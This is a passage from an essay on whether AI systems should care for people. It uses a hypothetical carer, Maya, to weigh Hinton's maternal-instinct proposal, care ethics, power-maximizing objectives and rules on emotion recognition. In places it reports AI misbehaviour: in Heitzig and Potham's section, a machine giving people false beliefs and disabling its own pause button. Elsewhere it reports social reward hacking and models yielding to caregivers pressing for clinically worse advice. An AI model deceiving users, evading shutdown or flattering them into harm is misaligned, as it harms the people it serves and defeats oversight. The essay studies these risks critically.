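Another objection, raised by Harrison Dupré in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, is that maternal instinct may not exist in the form Hinton describes. Many women feel no immediate connection with their baby, and research finds that the bond often grows over time. The journalist Chelsea Conaboy, author of a book on the subject, says that men constructed the idea of a ready-made instinct over decades and called it science. Some parents also neglect or beat their children.

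The maternal bond is partly learned, which may help Hinton's case, since machines learn too. Balogh starts from this and argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. Cases of abuse are a more serious problem for Hinton. He claims only that "most" of the machines would want to keep their maternal instinct, and he answers that if one machine mother goes rogue, the others will restrain her. Relatives, neighbors and courts protect children in roughly this way, but they can do so because an abusive parent is no stronger than they are. The caring machines would need a similar advantage over the rogue one, and they would need to notice the problem in time. If engineers copied a single design everywhere, one flaw might affect all the mothers at once.

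Mothers also usually favor their own child over a stranger's, and this narrow focus is partly how evolution made their care so strong. Hinton's proposal requires machines that care about everyone, which is closer to general benevolence than to love. If each machine loved only its own users, two machines might fight over a hospital bed as fiercely as two parents would. Hinton himself points out that people's values conflict, and compares aligning a machine with all of them to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. A machine that cared for everyone as a mother does would still face those conflicts.

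### Whether anyone should want a mother

Boran calls the image sexist, though not necessarily intentionally, because it treats care as feminine and women's self-sacrifice as natural, and depicts a woman cleaning up after the dangerous systems that powerful people build. Critics quote a phrase about giving AI the qualities of "traditional femininity", but it comes from Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, not from Hinton. Hinton has criticized technology leaders for imagining AI as a clever assistant, "probably female", and he called the wish to keep it subservient a "classic male view of the world". The criticism of the image is still fair, but Hinton could accept it with little change to his argument, which does not depend on the carer's sex. He could use "parent", "daughter" or "son" instead.

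Boran's other complaint is that power lies with a few companies, which build these systems to serve the people who pay them. She wants governance and accountability instead of a metaphor that shifts responsibility onto the machine. Hinton also wants regulation, which he compares to a steering wheel, and far more money for safety research. He thinks laws can influence which machines companies build but could not restrain a superintelligence that already existed and did not care about us. Boran could answer that he has given regulators nothing to check, since nobody can yet say what evidence would show that a machine cares.

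The most important objection is that a machine that cares for people as a mother does could limit their freedom. Mothers constantly overrule their children. They take away scissors, impose bedtimes and choose schools, and we approve because small children cannot decide these things well. Adults usually resent such treatment even when it does them good. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and a longtime friend of Hinton's, answered him at Ai4 the day after his 2025 talk. Li, who noted that she is a mother herself, said the mother was the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency." She said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to do so, however powerful the tool.

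Li and Hinton disagree mainly about what AI is. At the same conference a year later, Li again called it a tool. Drawing on her time in hospitals with her elderly parents, she gave the example of software that takes over a nurse's charting. A tool should not overrule anyone, so if AI remains one, Li is right and we don't need it to care for us as a mother would. If Hinton is right that AI will become much more intelligent than we are and pursue its own goals, insisting on human control will not preserve that control, and our dignity will depend on what the machine cares about.

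Her objection therefore sets a requirement for the kind of care the machine should have, and a mother's care for a baby is a bad guide to it. A baby has needs, but unlike Maya it has no projects, promises or considered opinions for its mother to respect. A machine that looked after Maya as if she were an infant might refuse the night shifts on her behalf and move her father into a home so that she could sleep. She treats her father better than that. When she chooses his clothes or his music, she goes by what he used to like, and she lets him do slowly what she could do faster. Hinton could use her care for her father as his model without changing the rest of his argument. He says that a mother wants her children to thrive, and for adults that includes running their own lives.

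Unlike a mother's authority, which ends when her children grow up, the machines' authority over people would not end. Hinton showed a slide in Toronto saying that the machines should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", so in his view people would never catch up with them. People who thought the machines were overruling them too often could appeal only to the machines.

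## The view that AI should support people's care for one another

A machine mother could do harm without overruling anyone. Suppose Maya's assistant phones her father every evening, reads to him, orders his medicine and reminds the nurse about his bad hip. He is well looked after, but Maya has less to do each month and gradually stops looking after him. Brian Christian and B. Scot Rousse would count this as a failure, even if father and daughter were content. On their view, protecting people's own capacity to love and commit themselves to one another matters much more than whether the machine feels anything.

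Christian finds the same fear in two stories. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), a Machine houses and feeds people in separate apartments, and according to its manual, parents' duties end at birth. A son asks his mother to visit him in person, but she stays only briefly and has little empathy for him. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), an automated house ties the children's shoes and entertains them so well that a psychologist tells the parents the house has replaced them in their children's affections. Christian concludes that good care leaves people able to care for each other and, where possible, to do without the carer.

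### How close AI training comes to caregiving

Christian compares caregiving with how engineers have given machines goals. When a designer writes the reward function, the machine resembles a subordinate working for a bonus. Parents offer bonuses too. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, then found that she was force-feeding him water to earn more. The payment had the same flaw as the reward that kept the racing boat circling in a harbour. But a parent who offers a dollar already wants something better for the child and can withdraw the offer when it backfires, while the machine has only the reward. The roles are also reversed, because in a family the carer designs the incentives, whereas with AI the person who needs help has to design them.

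Inferring goals from behaviour comes closer to care, and Christian likens it to an apprentice watching a teacher. A carer takes on a weaker person's goals, whereas the strong usually make the weak serve theirs. Children already do this at eighteen months, when they will spontaneously hand an adult something out of reach or open a door for someone whose hands are full. A machine that infers goals can do roughly the same, but it learns only from what a person can demonstrate. Maya's father can no longer make tea, so he never shows that he would like some. Carers also give help that nobody has asked for or demonstrated, and sometimes they refuse a request or physically stop someone. Christian asks what reward function carers are pursuing when they act this way, and inferring goals from behaviour doesn't answer this.

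Ratings by many people solve part of this problem, because people can recognize good help that they couldn't specify or demonstrate. Ratings also teach language models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a bomb or extorting a colleague, which the models usually decline because the raters or the company disapprove. But these refusals mostly protect other people. A carer who hides the car keys from Maya's father is also protecting him from his own choice, and the average opinion of strangers is a poor guide to when Maya needs that kind of protection.

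Christian lists four grounds on which someone might refuse a request from a person they care for. Suppose Maya tells the assistant to cancel her choir practice for good because she feels guilty about singing while her father sits alone. The assistant might refuse because its makers want carers to rest, and their goals override hers. It might predict that in five years she will be glad to have kept her friends. It might remind her that in the spring she said singing kept her sane, and treat that as a higher purpose that outweighs tonight's guilt. Or it might refuse on the ground that isolation is bad for carers, whatever they think.

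How Maya can respond depends on which of these grounds the assistant uses. She can answer the reminder by saying that she has changed her mind. She can dispute the prediction, though she can't disprove it. If the assistant relies on its makers' goals or on an objective standard, her disagreement doesn't count. Christian doesn't choose between the grounds. He cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that "wanting" and "liking" are separate systems in the brain, which helps explain why people pursue things that do them little good. But the finding shows only that Maya can be wrong about what is good for her, and the assistant can be wrong about that too.

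### Helping someone act for herself

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, argues in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023) that care does not fit the idea of a contract, in which independent people trade favours. On her account, carers have resources that the other person lacks, and give them without expecting a return. They extend their own interests to include the other person's, but do not simply add that person's goals to their own. They see that the other person has different goals, which may even conflict with their own, and still help that person get what is needed to pursue them.

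Carers can aim at different things, however. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on caregiving, distinguish a person's objective good, the person's own view of his good, and his ability to pursue goals for himself. They mention an aging parent who insists on staying in a house that may no longer be safe. Similarly, Maya's father might want to keep using a gas stove that he forgets to turn off. Maya could disconnect it for his safety or leave it alone because he wants it. If she cared most about his autonomy, she might buy a stove that switches itself off, so he could still cook his own eggs.

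Max Kleiman-Weiner, who builds computational models of social behaviour, has formalized the aim of autonomy. In the model that Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe in *The cognitive science of caregiving*, a carer and a learner spend one period together, and then the learner acts alone. The best carer maximizes the learner's expected utility in the later period. Suppose Maya has to apply for a care allowance. If the assistant fills in the form, the help is worth 10 to her today. If it explains the form while she fills it in, the help is worth 6. Next spring she will have to argue her father's case at a meeting without the assistant. The meeting will be worth 8 to her if she has learned the rules and 2 if she hasn't. Kleiman-Weiner's carer would therefore explain the form, although a helper that counted only today's benefit would fill it in.

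The result holds only if the assistant will eventually be absent. Parents die and teachers move on, but Maya could take her phone to every meeting for the rest of her life. If she never has to act alone, there is no reason under the model to teach her anything. The model also fits her father less well, because he will not become more independent. Kleiman-Weiner (2024) says in *Computational Principles of Caregiving* that in elderly care the emphasis shifts from enhancing capacity to preserving it.

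Gopnik's account gives a better reason for the assistant to hold back. She holds that people come to love others by looking after them, not the other way round. Fathers, grandparents and unrelated adults who actively look after babies show physiological changes similar to those of biological mothers, and these changes seem to influence whether they keep providing care. If the same holds for a daughter and an old man, an assistant that took over Maya's share of the care could weaken the love it was meant to support. Most of the evidence is about caring for the young, so this is still a conjecture. Caregivers interviewed for *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) similarly worried that delegating care to robots could erode people's skills and increase loneliness, although they also expected robots to make some patients more independent.

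Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't follow that the assistant should leave every chore to Maya. If she no longer spends her evenings on insurance forms, she may have more patience for her father. It is hard to know which tasks sustain the bond, and outsiders may guess wrong. Gopnik knows a home nurse who shops for her patients and sets rattraps in their rooms without reimbursement, because it seems the obvious thing to do. Maya may feel the same about cutting her father's hair, or she may long for someone else to do it.

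Carers also misjudge how much help people need. Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard studied more than 400 American parents of preschoolers and found that they often took over unnecessarily because they misjudged what their child could do or how much the child gained from trying. An assistant could make the same mistake with Maya and would have less reason to notice, since doing a task for her takes it almost no effort.

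Gopnik has mostly written about people caring for AI. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she casts AI as a child and suggests that people who raise children already know how to produce an intelligent being that shares their values and can also revise them. Christian and Rousse, more than Gopnik, apply her account to machines that look after adults.

### Rousse's four skills of care

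Stuart Russell has warned that people who leave machines to run civilization will become like passengers on a cruise ship and forget how to run civilization themselves. Rousse thinks people might suffer a worse loss and stop finding that anything matters to them. He divides the capacity to care into four skills that weaken without practice, and each would change how the assistant advises Maya.

Receptivity is the capacity to be struck by something before working out its use. An assistant that fills every gap in Maya's week and solves every small problem leaves her little room for it. An assistant that followed Rousse might keep her Sunday afternoon unplanned. It might also pass on the nurse's puzzled remark that Maya's father has started humming at night, rather than file it as a sleep disturbance.

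Articulation turns vague unease into words that other people can act on. Rousse's example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognize mistreatment at work and organize against it. If Maya said something was wrong with the weekends, the assistant would ask questions until she could name the problem, perhaps that her brother visits but never stays alone with their father. It would then leave her to write to her brother herself.

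Maya's choice about the job abroad calls for commitment under uncertainty, a willingness to stake herself on something without a guarantee. Rousse opposes systems that always recommend the best option, because they train people out of taking meaningful risks. The assistant would explain the tradeoffs and likely consequences without scoring the two lives. If Maya stayed, it would help her keep to that decision in a bad month, and reconsider it if her reasons had changed. Rousse would leave the choice to Maya because making it is part of caring, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would do so because her values may not be comparable with one another.

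The last skill Rousse describes is conscientious coordination, which means making requests and promises, and repairing things when someone lets the others down. Maya's assistant could agree a visiting rota with her brother's assistant in a few seconds. Rousse would have her ask her brother herself, because if he promises her he will take Tuesdays, he takes on an obligation that a calendar entry doesn't create.

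These suggestions are attractive, but they all take time, and Maya came to the assistant because she had none. She may also never send her brother a message unless the assistant drafts it. Rousse's test is whether a system supports a person's own effort or replaces it, and for an exhausted carer the same draft might do either. He also accepts that care is morally neutral. An assistant that strengthened Maya's devotion could make her better at a sacrifice her family unfairly expects of her. Rousse therefore adds that ethical care requires accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination. An assistant that took reciprocity into account would at least ask what her brother is doing to help.

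### Machine love, changing preferences and civic care

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) is an earlier proposal that applies a similar idea to software that never holds a conversation. It defines love for a machine as unconditional support that enables people to pursue their own growth and development autonomously. Lehman draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who treated love as a practical skill made up of care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. The machine need not feel affection, and Lehman would prefer that it didn't pretend to. It would help a lonely user find other people rather than offer itself as a companion.

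Lehman tested the idea in a grid world where a simulated person tries to satisfy needs in the order psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed, from food and shelter through belonging to self-realization. In one version, he added squares that looked very attractive but satisfied the need for belonging slowly, as social media might. The simulated person spent longer on belonging and met fewer needs overall. When an optimizer redesigned the world to maximize engagement, it filled the grid with these squares. The result follows almost directly from how Lehman built the simulated person, but it illustrates how a system can give people what they choose and still leave them worse off.

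He then had an old OpenAI language model read a log of the person's activities and judge, as a thoughtful friend would, whether the person was flourishing. The model wrongly concluded that everyone who spent hours on social media was stuck, including simulated users who had found a supportive online community. After it talked briefly with each user about how the time felt, it could tell which users were stuck. Language models played the users, so the experiment is weak evidence about real people, who may not know or admit that something is bad for them. Still, Maya's evenings at her father's bedside would look the same in a log whether they comforted her or wore her out, so the assistant would have to ask her. Lehman's system also told one user that it was sorry to hear how she felt, a kind of feigned emotion he wanted to avoid.

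Asking people is less reliable if the conversations change what they want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that a long relationship with an AI system shapes both the user's preferences and her judgment of whether the system meets them. Socioaffective alignment means fitting AI to human goals while accounting for this mutual influence. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. If an assistant consoled Maya so well each night that she stopped calling her friends, she might give it excellent ratings, even though no one had intended that result.

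Kirk and colleagues identify three conflicts that designers need to face. A person's present wishes can conflict with her future good. Her own judgment can become hard to separate from the system's influence. And a bond with an AI system can ease her loneliness while drawing her away from other people. They suggest deliberate friction, such as a nudge to attempt something before asking for help, but they don't say how heavily to weigh future good against present wishes. They also admit that nobody can reliably distinguish a legitimate change of preference from undue influence.

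Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, focus more on communities than on individual users. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out their programme, which draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care. Under its first five principles, AI systems should notice needs, take responsibility for meeting them, act competently, adjust to how the people they serve respond, and strengthen solidarity. Under the sixth, symbiosis, a system should belong to the community it serves and accept that there is a point at which it has done enough. Tang and Green compare such a system to a kami, a Shinto spirit that watches over one patch of land.

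Carers in Maya's town might run a small assistant that matched families who could cover each other's afternoons. If members complained that it kept sending the same two volunteers, they could change its rules. This would help Maya more than any advice about her attitude to guilt, and it would give her a say in what counts as help. But the principles are very general, and Tang and Green call their framework unfinished. Their goal of "relational health" covers people's relationships with AI as well as with each other, and it is unclear which should give way when the two compete, though Lehman would favour the human ones.

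### Who decides what is good for Maya

Suppose Maya herself asks the assistant to make the evening calls to her father. This view gives the assistant a reason to object that an ordinary assistant would not have, because she is asking it to replace her own care. Yet she may need those evenings to earn the rent, or the calls may upset them both. An assistant whose purpose is to protect people's capacity to love is therefore at constant risk of paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for her own good.

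Lehman answers that autonomy is part of flourishing, so a machine that overrode Maya would fail by its own standard. It should keep checking whether it is having the effect she wants, and she should be able to opt out or replace it. Kirk and colleagues would let a system try to change a user's behaviour with evidence and sound argument, if the user seeks this. Under these conditions, the assistant could tell Maya that her father sounds happier on the days she calls, ask whether she still wants it to make the calls, and make them if she says yes.

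This is a reasonable way to treat an adult, but it gives up much of what Christian wanted from a carer. A refusal only delays Maya if she can always switch to a more compliant assistant, and if she can't, somebody else has decided how she should live. Treating autonomy as one part of her good also leaves open how much weight it should get relative to the other parts. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that scores possible replies for autonomy support, supportiveness, and the risks of dependency and coercion. The developers chose the weights for these scores by hand and tested the system on synthetic conversations. Any assistant that balances autonomy against other goods needs such weights, explicit or not, and the philosophy of care does not supply them.

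In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, relatives and caregivers all put residents' autonomy ahead of care. One relative said that a robot "should motivate but not decide." The three groups agreed less when autonomy carried more risk. When a resident wanted to walk back to his room alone and might get lost, some caregivers said that safety came first.

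Current language models seem more likely to give in to people than to overrule them. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as medical advisers in 450 cases involving older adults, children and animals. When a simulated caregiver pressed for a clinically worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice within five exchanges in 70 percent of the cases it had first answered well, compared with about 19 percent when the caregiver expressed no preference. Among caregivers who wanted the worse option, those who stressed practical difficulties swayed every model more often than those who expressed fear or guilt. When an older patient could plausibly have asked for advice himself, the models gave in about as much to an adult child as to the patient, and they often didn't ask what the patient wanted.

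A language model wrote the caregivers' messages and another judged most of the advice, though two medical trainees who reviewed 60 conversations also found more failures under pressure. Some yielding may be sensible, since a plan Maya can't carry out won't help her father. But the failures often carried a risk of moderate or severe harm, and they support Christian's claim that a carer must be able to refuse. This is an easier case than refusing someone for their own good, because an assistant that refuses to help Maya take a dangerous shortcut with her father's medicine is protecting him, not being paternalistic towards her.

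The evening calls are a harder case because the loss would be mainly hers. The assistant could make them for six months and then ask whether she wants to take over again. By then she may have stopped missing them, and the assistant will have partly shaped her answer by making the calls.

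## The view that AI should help without reading or imitating emotion

The evening calls are hard to settle because they are personal. A designer could avoid the problem by limiting the assistant to finding a sitter, keeping track of the medicine and drawing up the rota. It wouldn't guess at Maya's guilt or tell her how well she is coping. Few writers defend all of this position, but many defend part of it. Some think good help doesn't depend on emotion. Others think machines read emotion badly and shouldn't be reading it, or that a machine that acts concerned deceives the people it helps.

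### Whether helpers need empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy often makes people worse at helping. He compares it to a spotlight because it directs attention to one person and away from everyone else. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were more willing to move her up the list, ahead of children who might need the treatment more. Bloom instead recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's good and reasoning about how to achieve it.

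An assistant that followed Bloom would check whether Maya could still pay the rent before cancelling her shift, even if she sounded miserable at eleven at night. But Bloom argues only against sharing other people's feelings. Rational compassion still requires concern for them, so Hinton could accept the whole argument and still ask for machines that care. The partiality Bloom dislikes is also less of a fault in caring for family than in deciding who comes first on a waiting list. Maya's father would not want her to treat him like any other old man. The assistant need not favor him itself, but its plans have to allow for the fact that Maya does.

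Bloom does not want machines to sound cold either. *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, proposes that machines' expressions of empathy could do people good, partly because they can be free of the usual human biases.

### A machine that increases people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) make a more radical proposal in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They describe a machine that tries to increase people's long-term power, meaning their ability to reach whatever goals they might have. It forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, because preferences change and behaviour does not reveal them reliably. Such an assistant would never have to decide whether guilt distorts Maya's love for her father or is part of it.

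The machine starts with a list of possible goals. Each is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as Maya spending Thursday evening with her father. For each goal g, the machine predicts how she would act if she had it, allowing for habits and mistakes, and estimates the probability V(g) that she would succeed. It then squares these probabilities and adds them up:

X = Σ V(g)²

Her power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of X. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. For example, two outcomes that she can bring about for certain give X = 2, but four that she can each bring about only half the time give X = 1. The general formula allows any exponent above 1, and Heitzig and Potham used 2 in their experiment.

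Suppose Maya might want to spend Thursday evening at home with her father, at work, or at choir practice. If nobody can sit with him, she has to stay home, so X is 1 and her power is 0 bits. A sitter who turns up 80 percent of the time raises X to 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28, or about 1.2 bits. A sitter who always turns up raises it to 3, or about 1.6 bits. The assistant would look for the reliable sitter without asking which of the three Maya prefers.

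The machine's reward at any moment depends on everyone's power:

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^η

Here η is slightly above 1, which discourages the machine from giving people a lot of power at one time and very little at another. The machine adds up this reward over the future, counting later moments a little less. It then chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but not always the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness in case their measure leaves out something important that a perfect maximizer would sacrifice.

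This formula protects Maya's father better than an assistance game with Maya alone, because he counts in his own right. His term is 1/2 if he can choose between two things, and it rises to 1 if he loses that choice. No number of new options for Maya can offset that increase if she already has at least one real choice. The machine would therefore resist moving him to a home where he decided nothing, even if the move freed her completely.

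The machine would also be considerate in asking Maya to confirm an order before carrying it out, especially one that nobody can reverse, such as giving up her father's flat. In a simple model where a patient person picks the wrong option 10 percent of the time, it asks twice more before acting. It would also limit the number of options it offers, to avoid overwhelming her. If β measures how reliably she picks the option she wants, as in the Boltzmann formula, the best number of options is about e^β − 1 when the exponent is 2. She would get six options at β = 2, when she has slept well, but only two at β = 1.

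Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world with one simulated person, who wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot had no information about this goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment shows that a machine can learn to help usefully from this objective alone. But it involved only one person and one door, so the robot faced no difficult choice about whom or what to help.

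### Whether it can tell what matters to Maya

By design, the formula gives every goal on the list the same weight. Suppose X is 2 and the assistant has time for one more task this week. It could arrange cover at work so that Maya can leave at once if her father is dying, which adds one goal and raises X to 3. Or it could find a canteen with two more kinds of lunch, which adds two goals and raises X to 4. The assistant would tend to choose the lunches because they raise X more.

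If the assistant looked further ahead, it would protect Maya's money, health and sleep, because they allow her to reach many later goals. But an hour at her father's deathbed may not lead to anything else she could want, and it matters to her whether or not it does.

One possible answer is to draw up a better list. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general. Such a list might include being with a dying parent and leave out choosing a sandwich. But whoever draws it up decides what matters, and a general list would be the same for Maya as for the woman whose father used to beat her.

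The better answer is that Maya can tell the assistant what she wants. The assistant assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so it gains by promising to follow instructions, because people can then use it to reach their goals. If Maya asks for cover at work, it will arrange it. But she has to think of asking, and an exhausted carer often needs help she hasn't thought of. Russell's assistant could infer from the shifts she has refused that her father comes first, and offer to arrange cover before she asks.

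Loyalty fits the measure badly for another reason. When Maya promised never to put her father in a home, she gave up an option, which the formula counts as a loss to her. It might count the promise as a gain to him, since he could rely on her. But the machine would not understand why she made the promise, and if she wanted help keeping it in a bad month, she would have to ask.

The calculation also has to account for emotion. If guilt would stop Maya from leaving her father with a sitter, hiring one doesn't make it much easier for her to get to choir practice. To estimate her chance of going, the machine has to predict how guilt will affect her decision. Heitzig and Potham suggest using observations to estimate how rationally a person will act, and the work they cite for this classifies mental workload from electrical recordings of the brain. Few people would find such recordings less intrusive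 than an assistant that asks how they feel.

Heitzig and Potham list the side effects, some of which are alarming. The machine might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It could tell Maya that her brother has agreed to take Tuesdays, and tell him that she is counting on it, before either has said anything. It might disable its own pause button if it judged itself useful enough. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing deception about other people's likely behaviour. To reduce people's dependence on the machine, they would have it assume a small chance that it will later fail or turn against people. This gives it a reason to teach Maya to manage without it, a reason that Kleiman-Weiner's carer lacked if it expected always to be there.

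### Reading faces

The evidence against emotion-reading machines is strongest for those that rely on faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, including studies of adults in several cultures, young children and people born blind. People do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But how they express an emotion varies greatly between cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation.

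A program that infers anger from a scowl can miss the many angry people who don't scowl and misread people who scowl for some other reason. Maya might scowl at an insurance form because she is concentrating. Barrett and colleagues conclude that facial movements are neither reliable nor specific enough to diagnose an emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's press release about their review, *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), they say that software that tracks job applicants' faces may detect the movements but not what they mean.

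Later work also suggests that facial expressions do not reliably indicate emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The average correlation between an emotion and its supposed facial expression was 0.31, and the expected expression appeared in only about 22 percent of emotional episodes. The paper's own study used photographs of actors, who might be expected to exaggerate the standard faces. According to Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*, the actors portrayed the same emotion in many different ways, and similar faces did not reliably express the same emotion.

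Some psychologists still think each basic emotion has its own facial expression, and that politeness, habit or differences in facial muscles can hide it. They may be right, but this doesn't help emotion-reading software much, because a camera records only the expression that appears on the face.

The evidence is much weaker against an assistant that works with language. Barrett and her colleagues stress that the meaning of a face depends on context, and Maya's assistant may have plenty of context. It has the news that the nurse resigned on Monday and Maya's message saying she dreads the weekend. It can take her at her word without diagnosing anything. It can still misread a message, but it can ask her what she meant, which most face-reading software never does.

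Better technology might resolve the complaint about accuracy, but it would strengthen the complaint about intrusion, because an employer could also use it to exploit Maya's worry about money. Defenders of modelling therefore need to say who will use the model and for what.

### What the European ban covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has dealt with this case by banning the sale and use of AI systems for inferring people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Act's preamble, such systems are unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalize, a criticism similar to Barrett's, and employers and schools have power over the people whose emotions they would be reading.

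The ban covers less than its wording might suggest. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude inference from written text. Maya's employer may not analyse her voice for signs of anxiety, but the ban does not stop it from searching her emails for them, although data protection law might. The Act also treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, so a system could still warn her that she is too tired to drive. The ban does not apply to an assistant that she uses at home to help with her father.

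It is sensible to draw the line according to who holds power, because Maya can switch off her own assistant more easily than she can refuse her employer. The exemption for text is harder to defend now that language models can infer a good deal from what people write. It makes little difference to Maya whether her employer's program used her voice or her emails to find the evening when she will give in.

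### Machines that seem to care

An assistant that never tried to read anyone's emotions could still imitate emotion, for example by saying it was proud of Maya. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI argues that companies should not build machines that seem to have an inner life. He imagines a system that shows every outward sign of consciousness without being conscious. It would have fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory and apparent desires, and it would make claims about its own experience. In August 2025 he thought engineers could build one within two or three years, mostly with existing methods.

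Suleyman says there is no evidence that current AI systems are conscious, and he calls the debate about it a distraction for now. He worries that people will believe they are conscious anyway. Some users already fall in love with chatbots or think the chatbots are gods. If many people become convinced that a machine suffers, he expects them to campaign for its rights, which would divide society further and draw attention away from people and animals. He therefore wants AI systems to present themselves only as AI systems, without claiming to feel shame, guilt or jealousy, or appealing for sympathy by saying that they suffer or want to be free. He would also build in moments that break the illusion and remind users that they are talking to an AI.

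But Suleyman wants more than a purely functional tool. He says he is "fixated on building the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable", and he accepts that many of the features that make a machine seem conscious also make it useful. Maya's assistant can't manage her father's medicine without a memory, or arrange a week of cover without planning. His rules can most easily remove the machine's talk about itself. The assistant could still tell Maya kindly that the nurse is coming on Friday, and readers like Festor's might still take the kindness for concern. Keeping emotion out of the model itself would be even harder, because language models contain emotion vectors, which are internal directions that correspond to emotion concepts.

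Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, agree with part of this. They argue that a machine should prompt emotional reactions that suit its real capacities and moral status, meaning how much it matters for its own sake. People "overshoot" when they react to a tool as if it were a friend, as when a parent pays for luxury chatbot features while a child needs emergency dental care. They consider it harmless to get absorbed in a story, so Maya could enjoy a game with a fictional companion as long as her ordinary attitudes returned afterwards.

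People can also "undershoot", caring less about a machine than it deserves. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a machine with human-like hopes and fears, housed in a bland box, that longs to live but can only display a message asking whether to delete the program. If such a machine existed, Suleyman's rules would make its users more likely to mistreat it. His rules suit current systems if he is right that they feel nothing, but he can't defend them as permanent while setting aside the question of whether machines are conscious.

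Hinton could raise a related objection. On Frankfurt's account of caring, a machine with the lasting aim of doing Maya good would be telling the truth if it said it wanted things to go well for her, even if it felt nothing. Banning such claims would then hide a fact she might want to know. But until someone can check whether a machine has this aim, it seems better for the assistant not to make such claims.

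### Care that no machine can replace

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared on 25 May 2026. In the passage LaPresse (2026) quotes, he urges people to "remain profoundly human" and says that no machine will ever be able to replace humanity in its splendour. He writes that true progress comes from a heart open to others and an intelligence willing to listen. His objection doesn't depend on what people believe about machines. An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), dealt more directly with simulated care. It held that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy, and that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person.

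Someone who doesn't share the Pope's faith can still accept much of this. Maya's father may want his daughter to think of him, and a machine that says the same words on the phone doesn't give him that, even if he enjoys the call. Christian would agree but add that a machine can help by leaving Maya enough time to phone. The Pope objects to replacing people, so his argument gives no reason to reject a better rota.

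Her father's dementia also weakens the usual defence of imitated care, that users know it is simulated. He might forget within a minute that the voice on the phone was a machine's. Reminding him repeatedly would be honest but possibly cruel, while saying nothing would let him believe that someone was thinking of him. The case against imitation is stronger for people in his position than for Maya, whatever experiments find about the harms of warm chatbots in general.

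### China's rules on human-like services

China lets companies imitate care but makes them responsible for some of the effects. Its rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). They would probably cover a companion that talked to Maya's father every evening, but not a program that only drew up her rota.

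Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that concerned the authorities. Providers must limit excessive use and offer users a convenient way to leave. Services may not produce content for minors that triggers extreme emotional responses. Just Security describes the rules as an attempt to regulate emotional attachment directly and nationwide, and contrasts them with American state laws, which mostly concern child protection and suicide prevention.

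The rules also require platforms to detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis, as Xinhua (2026) reported when they took effect. A provider that refuses to read emotion therefore can't comply. This creates a privacy problem, because a company has to monitor very personal conversations to notice that someone is in trouble. But not monitoring them may be worse for anyone who confides in a machine.

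Suppose Maya writes to her AI assistant at two in the morning that she can't do this any more. An assistant that ignored emotion might offer to move her Thursday shift. A better one would recognize that she might be in danger, ask her directly whether she was safe, give her the number of a crisis line and offer to call her brother. It would need to model her distress to do this, but could do so without claiming to share it.

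## Whether predicting people requires a term for care and loyalty

An assistant that ignored Maya's feelings would still have to predict whether she will turn up for a shift. The simplest assumption is that people do whatever is best for themselves.

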